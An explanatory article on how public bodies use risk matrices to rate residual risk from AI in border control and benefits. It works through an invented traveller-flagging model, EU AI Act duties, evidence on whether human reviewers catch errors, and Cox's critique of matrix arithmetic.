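# Residual risk matrices and decisions on acceptable risk for AI in border control and public services

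## What residual risk is and how a matrix rates it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has put safeguards in place. A risk matrix is a grid that rates a risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Public bodies use the matrix when they decide whether to adopt a system that could hurt people. Officials rate the system on the grid, list the safeguards, and rate it again with those safeguards in place. Someone then decides whether the second rating, which is the residual risk, is acceptable. These systems now include AI that scores travellers, benefit claimants and people of interest to the police. Many of the harms are to people's rights rather than their bodies, such as a wrongful search, a stopped payment or a refused asylum claim.

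### The sequence and its terms

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, sets out the usual sequence in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), which follows the international standard ISO 31000. An institution first identifies what could go wrong and records it in a register. It then analyses each risk for likelihood and effect on people, and compares the result with its own criteria for what it will tolerate. Where a risk is too high, the institution chooses measures, carries them out and checks whether they worked. It can stop there if the remaining risk is acceptable; otherwise it adds measures and repeats the process. If no reasonable measure is enough, the institution has to consult the EDPS and find another way to meet its need.

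A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, and harm is damage to a person's health, property or rights. If benefits software misreads joint bank accounts, that flaw is the hazard. The harm is the three weeks a claimant spends without money after the software misreads their account and a caseworker acts on the result. Safeguards can work at any of these stages. Better data removes the hazard, a caseworker who checks the bank statement catches the error before it causes harm, and a quick emergency payment reduces the harm.

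CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies, treats risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The initial risk, which many government forms call inherent risk, is the rating before counting safeguards. The residual risk is the rating afterwards. A system usually has several residual risks, and the overall residual risk is all of them judged together. This requires a separate judgement because many small risks, each tolerable alone, can together make a system too risky to run.

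It also matters whose risk the matrix rates. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a ministry's objectives include staying within budget and avoiding bad publicity. The EDPS addresses this by assuming that the institution's objective is to process personal data without impeding people's fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC go further and exclude risks faced by organisations from their draft. For AI that makes or shapes decisions about people, severity should be rated by the effect on the person concerned. If the form doesn't specify this, officials may rate a wrongful refusal by how much trouble it would cause the department.

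### Reading the matrix

A typical grid has five bands on each axis. *Risk Matrices* (Pickering and Cowley, 2010) includes the following example from workplace safety, where a minor consequence is an injury that needs first aid and a catastrophic one is a death. The numbers, added here, rank the bands on each axis from 1 to 5, and each cell shows the product of its two numbers.

| Likelihood | Insignificant (1) | Minor (2) | Moderate (3) | Major (4) | Catastrophic (5) |
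|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (5) | High (5) | High (10) | Extreme (15) | Extreme (20) | Extreme (25) |
| Likely (4) | Medium (4) | High (8) | High (12) | Extreme (16) | Extreme (20) |
| Possible (3) | Low (3) | Medium (6) | High (9) | High (12) | Extreme (15) |
| Unlikely (2) | Low (2) | Low (4) | Medium (6) | High (8) | High (10) |
| Rare (1) | Low (1) | Low (2) | Medium (3) | High (4) | High (5) |

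An assessor picks the row of the grid that fits the harm's likelihood and the column that fits its severity, then reads the cell where they meet. A likely but minor harm gets a high risk rating.

A cell can get its rating in two ways. In a lookup table, the designers choose each cell's rating in advance. In a scored matrix, the assessor multiplies the two numbers and compares the product with cut-off points, for example 1 to 4 for low, 5 to 9 for medium, 10 to 14 for high, and 15 or more for extreme. The two methods can disagree. Three cells in the table have a product of 4, and Pickering and Cowley rate one low, one medium and one high. The cell they rate high is for a rare but major harm, which would be low under the example cut-offs.

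The EDPS describes risk as likelihood multiplied by impact, yet its own four-by-four example only makes sense as a lookup table. A "low" likelihood of "limited" harm comes out as medium, while an "unlikely" but "very significant" harm comes out as very high. If each axis runs from 1 to 4, both products are 4. Whoever designed that grid wanted severe harms to rank high even when they are improbable. That is a reasonable policy, but it is a policy, and an assessor who believes the formula will miss it. (The multiplication has worse problems than this one.)

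A risk matrix colours each risk by its rating, usually red for the highest and green for the lowest, which is why people also call it a heat map. In many organisations the colour triggers an action. Pickering and Cowley describe a rule under which work stops when a hazard is high, goes ahead when it is low, and goes ahead with set precautions in between. Under a rule like that, the decision depends largely on where someone drew the boundaries between colours before seeing the case.

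The words on the axes need definitions too, because one official may call an event "possible" that another calls "unlikely". Some bodies define them with numbers. In a US military table, *Mishap Risk Management Process Probability Categories*, an event is "frequent" for a single item if its probability over the item's life is greater than 1 in 10, and "likely" if it is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. A separate column covers a whole fleet, where "frequent" means that the event happens continuously. An event that is rare for any one item can therefore be routine for the organisation that owns the fleet.

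### Where the matrix came from

The risk matrix comes from weapons engineering. AcqNotes' *Risk Reporting Matrix*, on a reference site about US defence procurement, dates it to 1984 and traces it to MIL-STD-882, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard. The standard is still in use, and a later edition, *MIL-STD-882E*, added a probability level called "Eliminated" for hazards that engineers have removed. Civilian agencies borrowed the format. NIFC's *Risk Assessment Matrix*, from the centre that coordinates wildfire response across US agencies, uses the military severity classes, from negligible to catastrophic, and the same split between the individual and the fleet.

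The Australian and New Zealand standard 4360 helped spread the approach from engineering to general management, including public administration. ISO 31000, which replaced it in 2009, sets out a process for identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risk. It leaves the choice of rating tool to organisations, many of which use a matrix. EN ISO/IEC 23894 (ISO/IEC, 2024) later adapted the process for AI, building on the structure of ISO 31000.

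Public bodies had practical reasons to adopt the matrix. It lets officials rate a risk in words when they lack the data to measure its probability. The EDPS notes that the data for a quantitative assessment are often difficult to collect, and Pickering and Cowley add that most organisations have too few incidents to calculate from. The matrix also provides a record. Data protection law obliges EU institutions to identify and reduce risks to people and to demonstrate how they did so, and a completed grid with a red cell before and a yellow cell after looks like a demonstration. Pickering and Cowley list justifying a proposal among the matrix's ordinary uses, alongside ranking risks and showing that a safeguard works. None of this is evidence that matrices lead to better decisions, and Pickering and Cowley found little scientific analysis of whether they do.

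### The EU AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act places one duty on providers and another on deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A border agency that builds and uses its own model is both. Under Article 9, which the European Commission's *Article 9* page reproduces as amended, providers of high-risk systems must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, until the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are "judged to be acceptable". Deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) if they are public bodies, or private bodies that provide public services. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists its contents. Before first use, they must describe who is likely to be affected,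 the specific harms those people face, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harms occur, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, of the results. Article 27 contains neither a matrix nor the term residual risk. Both duties are relevant here because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes border control, migration and asylum, policing, and access to essential public services such as benefits.

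The duties apply from 2 December 2027. They were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for everything on the Annex III list. Lawmakers said technical standards and national supervision were running late. Systems already in service on 2 December 2027 come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. The form for the deployer's assessment is still a draft, and the public can comment on it until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

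### An invented border model

Suppose a border authority has built a model that scores arriving travellers and flags some for secondary inspection, a longer check away from the passport desk. Ten million people arrive each year, and officers should stop 1,000 of them, for example because they are travelling on someone else's passport. The model flags 80% of those 1,000 and 0.5% of everyone else.

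| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be stopped | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Should not be stopped | about 50,000 | about 9,949,000 | 9,999,000 |

The model classifies 99.5% of travellers correctly, but only about one in 63 of the people it flags is someone officers should stop. People with nothing against them outnumber the others by 9,999 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than a high success rate among the others produces correct ones. The flags are still informative, since a flagged traveller is about 157 times as likely as the average arrival to be someone officers should stop. The rating is supposed to help decide whether that information is worth 50,000 needless inspections a year.

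This would legally be a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page describes a nearly identical model, which turns a traveller's history, travel patterns and watch-list matches into a score that border guards use when deciding on second-line checks. The Commission adds that such a system does not qualify for the Act's exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, because the score influences how officers treat a particular person. Software that selected vehicles for technical inspection without assessing the people inside would not be high-risk.

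The authority now has to place the harm on the grid. The harm is what happens to a false positive, a traveller whom the model wrongly flags. For the initial rating the authority assumes no safeguards, so every flag leads straight to secondary inspection. It has rewritten the severity bands to suit a border:

- **Insignificant:** a delay of a few minutes.
- **Minor:** a short interview.
- **Moderate:** a search of bags and phone, a wait of some hours, perhaps a missed connection.
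- **Major:** detention or a wrongful refusal of entry.
- **Catastrophic:** return to a country where the person faces persecution or death.

Most wrong flags have moderate consequences, but a few will have worse ones. The authority should enter those worse outcomes in its register as separate risks, each with its own likelihood.

Likelihood is harder to rate, because it differs for the traveller and the authority. A traveller with nothing against them has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly flagged on each arrival. That falls just below the military table's second band for a single item, and if the bands continue in tenfold steps, it lands in the third of five, "possible". The matrix rates a possible, moderate risk as high. For the authority, wrong flags happen about 137 times a day, which puts them in the top band, "almost certain", and raises the rating to extreme. Both figures are correct,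 but the total suits the authority's decision better, because it is deciding whether to run the model on everyone. The chance per traveller would stay at 0.5% even if arrivals doubled and another 50,000 people a year went through the inspection room.

The authority defines its likelihood bands by the number of people harmed in a year: fewer than 10 is rare, 10 to 100 unlikely, 100 to 1,000 possible, 1,000 to 10,000 likely, and more than 10,000 almost certain. With 50,000 people wrongly flagged, the initial rating is almost certain for likelihood and moderate for severity. This gives a score of 15, which falls in the extreme band and is coloured red. The authority's rules do not allow a model in a red cell to go live without safeguards.

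## How safeguards turn an initial rating into a residual one

The border authority lists its safeguards and rates the harm on the grid again to move the model out of the red cell. A safeguard justifies a lower rating only if it makes the harm less likely or less severe. Whether it reduces likelihood or severity depends mostly on when it takes effect.

### What each safeguard changes

The authority might consider the following safeguards.

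| Safeguard | When it takes effect | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the score at which the model flags someone | Before the flag | Likelihood |
| An officer who checks each flag and can clear the traveller | Before the inspection | Likelihood |
| A time limit on inspections, and a supervisor's approval for phone searches | During the inspection | Severity |
| Deleting the flag after an inspection finds nothing | After the inspection | Likelihood of another wrongful stop |
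| Refunding a missed connection | After the inspection | Severity, for the financial loss only |
| A log of decisions, a notice in the arrivals hall, an ethics policy | No direct effect | Neither |

Appeals and corrections usually lower severity, and faster ones lower it more. If a benefits office wrongly stops a payment but restores it two days after a phone call, the claimant loses little. If the appeal takes five months, the claimant goes without the payment for that long. Green (2021) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that appeals come after the harm and tend to be slow. An appeal can also lower likelihood if it is decided before the harm occurs. If an asylum seeker may stay in the country until a judge rules, the appeal makes a wrongful removal less likely, though it does little for someone the authority has already sent back.

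The safeguards in the last row can still be worth having. A log lets the authority find out whether officers really check the flags, but it protects people only once someone reads it and acts on it. Insurance and a plan for handling the press don't belong in the table, because they reduce only the authority's own risk.

### Design first, then control, then inform

Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible (point (a)). For risks they cannot eliminate, they must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate (point (b)). They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training (point (c)). *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German electrotechnical association VDE, interprets the article as setting no priority among these measures and says the draft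 European standard EN 18228 makes them a strict hierarchy. The article's wording does suggest an order, though, because point (b) covers risks that remain after design.

The safeguards come in this order because a better threshold protects every traveller without anyone having to notice a mistake, while an officer's check only works if the officer has the time and confidence to disagree with the model's flag. Training is weaker still, because the officer has to remember it while a queue waits at the desk. For the border model, the authority would first raise the threshold or remove an input that produces many wrong flags. It would then add the officer's check, and finally tell officers that only about one flag in 63 is correct.

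Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The deployer decides how many officers are on shift. Where the provider and deployer are separate bodies, the provider can rate its residual risk on the assumption that someone checks every flag, then sell the system to an agency that has no staff to check them.

### How safeguards get too much credit

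Assessors most often lower a rating too far by counting a safeguard that exists only on paper. They write "an officer will review each flag" and move the harm down a band before any officer has reviewed one. Some forms build this in, such as Canada's federal questionnaire, which applies a fixed deduction to the score once an agency reports enough safeguards. Pickering and Cowley note that matrices can encourage people to adjust likelihood or severity until they reach the score they want. An untested safeguard makes this easy because there is no measurement to check the new figure against. The draft standard from CEN-CENELEC has separate clauses for choosing risk controls and for implementing and verifying them.

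Assessors also count the same safeguard twice. Suppose the engineers chose the model's threshold to keep wrong flags down to 0.5%. The figure of 50,000 wrong flags a year already reflects that choice, so crediting a "cautious threshold" on the form subtracts its benefit a second time. The same thing happens when a form lists human review, the power to override and staff training as three safeguards, because all three describe one officer looking at one screen.

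Treating dependent safeguards as independent is harder to spot. Suppose each of two officers wrongly upholds 20% of wrong flags, and a traveller goes to inspection only if both uphold the flag. If they judge independently, 4% of wrong flags get through (20% of 20%). If the second officer always follows the first one's decision, 20% get through, the same as with one officer. Real reviewers fall between these two cases. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw an earlier decision about the pair, which shifted their own judgement whether they believed a computer or a person had made it.

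*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, which recognises people at a distance, before the deployer acts on it. Border authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

A human reviewer's mistakes can also depend on the machine's. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, collected photographs of different people whom commercial face recognition algorithms had wrongly matched. They asked 801 untrained volunteers whether each pair showed the same person, without revealing the algorithm's decision. The volunteers accepted about 8.5% of the wrong matches made at the loosest settings, where an algorithm wrongly matches between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs, and about 21% of those made at the strictest,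 where it wrongly matches between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. A stricter setting produces fewer wrong matches, but those that remain involve people who look very alike.

Tightening the setting a hundredfold would therefore cut the errors that survive both checks by a factor of roughly 40. That is still a large improvement, but an assessor who measured the reviewers at the loose setting and assumed they would do as well at the strict one would underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of about 2.5. The border authority could make the same mistake. If a higher threshold cut wrong flags from 50,000 to 20,000 and officers still cleared 90% of them, 2,000 people would be wrongly held. If the remaining flags looked more convincing and officers cleared only 75%, 5,000 people would be wrongly held, as many as under the old threshold with a 90% clearance rate.

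Finally, a safeguard can create a new risk. Volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues recognised only 67% of true matches, so a reviewer who catches the machine's mistakes may also reject many of its correct answers. (Three quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have biased volunteers towards that answer.) At a border, rejecting a correct match could mean refusing to believe that a passport belongs to the traveller presenting it.

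Telling people how accurate an AI is can make them worse at catching its errors, even when the figure is close to the truth. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, had 94 people match faces with advice from an AI that was right about 93% of the time. They told participants that its accuracy was 95%, 70% or unknown. When the AI was wrong, the odds of a correct answer were about one and a half times as high for people told 70% or given no figure as for people told 95%.

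Requiring officers to justify or correct each AI mistake might lead them to accept more of those mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants who had to correct the AI errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. If overriding the AI to clear a traveller takes a form and sending them to inspection takes one click, some officers will choose inspection to avoid the form.

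### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Human review deserves closer attention than the other safeguards because so many systems rely on it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes it as fast becoming the default safeguard in US rules on government AI. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, override them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that reviewers cannot reliably provide that oversight. In one of his examples, London police using live face recognition overestimated the credibility of its matches about threefold. Green's larger objection is that nominal review gives agencies a false sense of security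 and makes it easier to adopt a flawed system.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers stop a system from discriminating. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game about repaying money, and used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, and the "fair" version left them out. The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, who each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had the fair version, and some had the generic version with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

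The professionals followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The generic AI strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, and with its advice the professionals made choices that disadvantaged women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, because the professionals overrode its advice in line with their own preferences.

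Participants often disagreed with the AI, but not in the cases where disagreement would have prevented discrimination. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that a border authority's officers correct the model's errors. The experiment was artificial, with payments of a few euros and little information about each applicant, and real recruiters might take more care. However, professionals in follow-up interviews said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of what was fair, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

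Wrong advice also misleads reviewers in face matching, which is closer to border work. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments modelled on automated passport gates, in which accuracy fell whenever the label on the screen was wrong. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an experiment in which 129 participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer, saw the advice of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. The advice improved their accuracy overall, most of all when they had least time. But their accuracy fell when the advice was wrong, and on average they did worse than the system would have done alone. Passport officers also work under time pressure, though the targets Hua and colleagues cite are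 longer, at 40 to 70 seconds per passenger.

The worst result comes from a simulation of police searches, in which software offers several possible matches for a suspect's face. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), the researchers attached random similarity scores to the candidates, none of whom was the culprit. Participants thought the candidates with high scores looked more like the suspect, and 74% identified an innocent person.

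Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and those of the nine that did the same found much weaker effects. Many of the other studies paid online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake or expertise. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9%.

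In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessing tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Risk assessors can't conclude from this that the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors, because the 560 assessments include ones in which the AI was right.

An assessor could find a study to support almost any clearance rate. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that the experiments mostly use artificial checking tasks, and few resemble a border desk. At the desk, about 62 of every 63 flags are wrong. In *You shall not pass*, a series of experiments on checking identity documents, people made more errors on whichever kind of case was rarer. Officers who almost never see a correct flag may therefore clear nearly everyone, including the 800 people the model flagged correctly. The high clearance rate would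 look like excellent protection for innocent travellers, but the model would no longer be useful.

### The border model's second rating

Suppose the authority adds an officer's check at the passport desk and changes nothing else. If officers clear 90% of the 50,000 wrong flags, about 5,000 people a year are still wrongly held for inspection. If they clear 50%, about 25,000 are. Severity stays at moderate (3) because the inspection is the same for those who still go through it. The likelihood bands the authority set earlier give the following results.

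| Wrong flags cleared | People wrongly held per year | Likelihood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | Almost certain (5) | Extreme (15) |
| 50% | 25,000 | Almost certain (5) | Extreme (15) |
| 79% | 10,500 | Almost certain (5) | Extreme (15) |
| 81% | 9,500 | Likely (4) | High (12) |
| 90% | 5,000 | Likely (4) | High (12) |
| 97% | 1,500 | Likely (4) | High (12) |

If a system wrongly flags 50,000 people a year, a check that clears half of them spares 25,000 people but leaves the rating at extreme. Raising the share cleared from 79% to 81% spares only another 1,000 people but lowers the rating from extreme to high.

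The authority's boundary at 10,000 people happens to separate the 50% and 90% results. If its top band had started at 1,000 people, both results would be rated almost certain and extreme, and the grid would not show that one harms five times as many people as the other. Moving the boundary would not solve this, because any band that covers a tenfold range can hide a difference of nearly that size. Under the authority's own bands, for example, 1,500 and 9,500 people get the same rating. The simplest remedy is to write the estimated number of people beside the colour.

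The authority could also reduce severity by limiting inspections to a short interview unless the officer found specific grounds for a search. Most wrong flags would then have minor consequences (2). With 90% cleared, the score would fall to 8, which is medium under the authority's cut-offs. The authority would need inspection records to show that officers kept to the limit.

### Evidence for a lower rating, and reasons to reopen it

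Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, argued that the AI Act should require tests of whether human oversight works, and that nobody should rely on oversight that fails them. Green would have agencies produce evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Article 9 of the final Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before use against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The authority has this duty because it is the border model's provider, and it could reasonably hold the officer's check to the same standard.

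The authority could take 100 past flags that inspections showed to be wrong and mix them into officers' ordinary work, using the usual screen and queue. If officers cleared 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true clearance rate would be about 83% to 94%. This corresponds to roughly 2,800 to 8,700 people wrongly held each year. The whole range is within the "likely" band, which would support a rating of high. If officers cleared 85, the lower end of the interval would be about 77%, which corresponds to more than 11,000 people wrongly held each year. The authority should then keep the rating at extreme until it has tested more cases.

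The test also has to include correct flags, or officers could score perfectly by clearing everyone. A test with 50 correct flags would need about 3,000 wrong ones to keep the proportions realistic. The authority may have to use a less realistic mix and allow for the effect that the rarity of correct flags has on officers' judgement.

An average can also hide discrimination. Suppose 80% of wrong flags fall on travellers from one group of countries, and officers clear 95% of those flags but only 70% of the wrong flags on everyone else. The overall clearance rate is still 90%, but the other travellers, who receive a fifth of the wrong flags, make up 3,000 of the 5,000 people wrongly held. The Joint Research Centre's results give an authority good reason to check for such differences before it accepts a single figure.

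How the authority organises the work affects whether the test result lasts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and ensuring that overriding it does not harm their careers when managers measure their speed. It also cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A clearance rate measured in the first month may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in the second year.

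Under Article 9, providers must re-evaluate risks using data from monitoring a system in service. For the border model, the authority could repeat the test with known cases every few months and record the results for each group of travellers. It should decide beforehand what reopens the rating, such as a clearance rate near 80%, where the harm returns to the top band. Any change to the model or its threshold should also reopen it, because the officers' results apply only to the kind of flags they saw in the test. Traffic matters too, because if arrivals doubled and officers still cleared 90% of wrong flags, the number of people wrongly held would rise to 10,000, the edge of the top band.

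Someone must also be responsible for acting on these figures. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, recommends recording who justifies the assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. It also says that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. The border officers see only flagged travellers, so their records can reveal wrong flags but not the 200 people a year whom the model misses. To find those people, the authority would have to inspect a random sample of travellers the model did not flag. Nearly all of the travellers in the sample would have done nothing wrong, so the authority would also have to enter the harm of inspecting them in its register.

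## Where the arithmetic of risk matrices fails

When officers clear 90% of wrong flags, the border model's score falls from 15 to 12 and its rating from extreme to high. The authority will probably want to use that rating in comparisons, for example to rank wrongful inspections against other risks in its register or to judge which of two safeguards reduced risk more. These comparisons work only if larger risks get higher ratings than smaller ones, and most grids break this rule for some risks.

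### What a consistent grid requires

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines how closely the ratings in a risk matrix can match the risks they represent. It measures probability and severity on scales from 0 to 1 and defines risk as their product, so a hazard with probability 0.5 and severity 0.4 has a risk of 0.2. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains Cox's conditions and proofs.

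Cox sets three conditions for risk matrices. Weak consistency means that every risk in the top category (red) is larger than every risk in the bottom one (green). Betweenness means that if a hazard's probability and severity both rise gradually, its colour cannot go from green to red without passing through an intermediate colour. Consistent colouring means that equal risks get the same colour. No grid can fully meet the last condition, because lines of equal risk are curved and cell edges are straight. Cox therefore applies it only to the red and green cells and allows the intermediate ones to break it.

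The first result is that a red cell can never share an edge with a green one in a weakly consistent matrix. Suppose a grid divides each axis into fifths, and a green cell covers probabilities from 0.2 to 0.4 and severities from 0.6 to 0.8. The cell directly above it, covering probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, is red. A hazard near the top right of the green cell, with probability 0.39 and severity 0.79, has a risk of 0.31. One near the bottom left of the red cell, at 0.41 and 0.61, has a risk of 0.25. The green hazard has the larger risk, which breaks weak consistency. The same happens at any shared edge, because a curve of equal risk slopes down across it, leaving some risks on the green side larger than some on the red side.

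The second result is that no red cell can lie in the left column or the bottom row. Those cells extend down to zero on one axis, so each contains some risks close to zero. A hazard with probability 0.9 and severity 0.01 has a risk of 0.009, which is lower than most risks in the green corner cell. Together, the two results imply that a grid needs at least three colours.

With all three conditions in place, Cox proves that every cell in the left column and bottom row must be green, and that no cell in the second column or second row can be red. A three-colour grid with three or four bands on each axis then has only one valid colouring. A five-by-five grid has two, according to Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. This is the four-by-four version:

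| Probability | Severity 0–0.25 | Severity 0.25–0.5 | Severity 0.5–0.75 | Severity 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.5–0.75 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.25–0.5 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0–0.25 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Even a grid that meets every condition can rate the smaller of two risks higher. In this grid, no green cell contains a risk above 0.25, and no red cell contains one below 0.25. But a hazard with probability and severity both 0.26 is yellow with a risk of 0.07, while one with probability 0.95 and severity 0.24 is green with a risk of 0.23.

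Few real grids look like this one. In Pickering and Cowley's workplace example, only four of the nine cells in the left column and bottom row are rated low, and a rare catastrophe is rated high. The EDPS's grid also rates severe but improbable harms high, presumably as a matter of policy. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) criticise the product formula because it can class an extreme harm as minimal when it is improbable. They argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which assessors consider severity before spending effort on probability. Cox's theorem means that an organisation with such a policy cannot also describe its ratings as probability times severity, though the theorem doesn't prove the policy wrong.

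### Range compression and rank reversal

Cox calls it range compression when a matrix gives very different risks the same rating. If each axis runs from 0 to 1 and is divided into fifths, a hazard at 0.21 on both axes shares a cell with one at 0.39 on both. Their risks, the products of the two values, are 0.044 and 0.152, so the second is about 3.4 times as large. Wider bands make this worse. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Risk Matrices*, adjacent bands typically differ by a factor of ten, in which case risks within a single cell can differ by a factor of 100.

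Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Only pairs with one red and one green hazard count, because hazards of the same colour are tied and a yellow hazard may be ranked in the wrong order against a red or green one. The share depends on the grid and on where the hazards fall. If hazards are spread evenly, the valid three-by-three colouring, with five green cells and one red, separates about 12% of pairs, and the four-by-four grid above separates about 22%. Both grids follow Cox's rules, which most matrices do not.

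Rank reversal, where the smaller risk gets the higher rating, is the more serious fault. Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses an older edition of the US military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency band. The matrix rates the first leak medium because an ounce counts as negligible, and the second high because ten pounds counts as marginal or critical. But over a week the first leak spills 52.5 pounds and the second spills ten.

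Reversal becomes systematic when severe harms are rare and mild ones common. Cox illustrates this with a two-by-two grid, cut at 0.5 on both axes, and a set of hazards whose probability always equals 0.75 minus their severity. The grid rates a hazard high if both values are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

| Severity | Probability | Rating | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
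| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

Every hazard rated low has a risk of at least 0.125, while every hazard rated medium, whether mild and probable or severe and improbable, has a lower risk. The grid therefore puts any two hazards with different ratings in the wrong order. If severities are spread evenly along the line and the authority breaks ties with a coin toss, it will order about 28% of pairs correctly. Tossing a coin for every pair would get 50% right, which is why Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

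In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) expect this pattern in many situations where people use matrices, because decades of risk management have made the worst harms rare. They tested the problem on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The frequencies ranged from less than one in a million to nine in ten, and the severe infections were much rarer (the rank correlation was −0.81). They placed the infections on a grid adapted from criteria used by the UK's National Health Service, then calculated each risk as frequency times severity.

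The results showed clear range compression, with infections rated low differing in risk by a factor of 1,000. They showed no reversal, because every infection rated medium had a larger calculated risk than every infection rated low. Vatanpour and colleagues had to add invented cases that fitted the trend in their data to produce one. Two of these cases were rated medium with risks of 0.2 and 0.5, while TT virus, a real case rated low, had a risk of 3. They concluded that the fault was real but limited in practice, and that matrices should inform decisions without driving them. However, they used only one dataset, which had no cases in the upper categories, so the evidence is weak either way.

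### Multiplying rank numbers

The border authority calculates its scores by multiplying a likelihood rank by a severity rank. These ranks only show order, like finishing places in a race, where coming fourth does not mean taking twice as long as the runner who came second. Krisper points out that arithmetic on such ordinal scales is undefined. Assessors would hesitate to multiply "likely" by "moderate", but replacing the words with 4 and 3 makes the multiplication look legitimate. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, found that multiplication is the most common way to fill in the cells, and that nobody offers guidance on which formula to use.

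Suppose each step on either axis stands for a tenfold increase. A hazard with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, and one with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6. The first is ten times less likely but a hundred times more severe, so its risk is ten times larger, yet it has the lower score.

The authority's own bands produce the same error. If the model's flags led to five people a year being returned to persecution, the harm would be rare and catastrophic and would score 5. If they led to 500 short interviews, the harm would be possible and minor and would score 6. Both are medium, with the interviews slightly ahead. On a severity scale with tenfold steps, the returns are a thousand times worse per person and the total harm is ten times larger. (Most people would put the difference far higher, if the two harms belong on one scale at all.)

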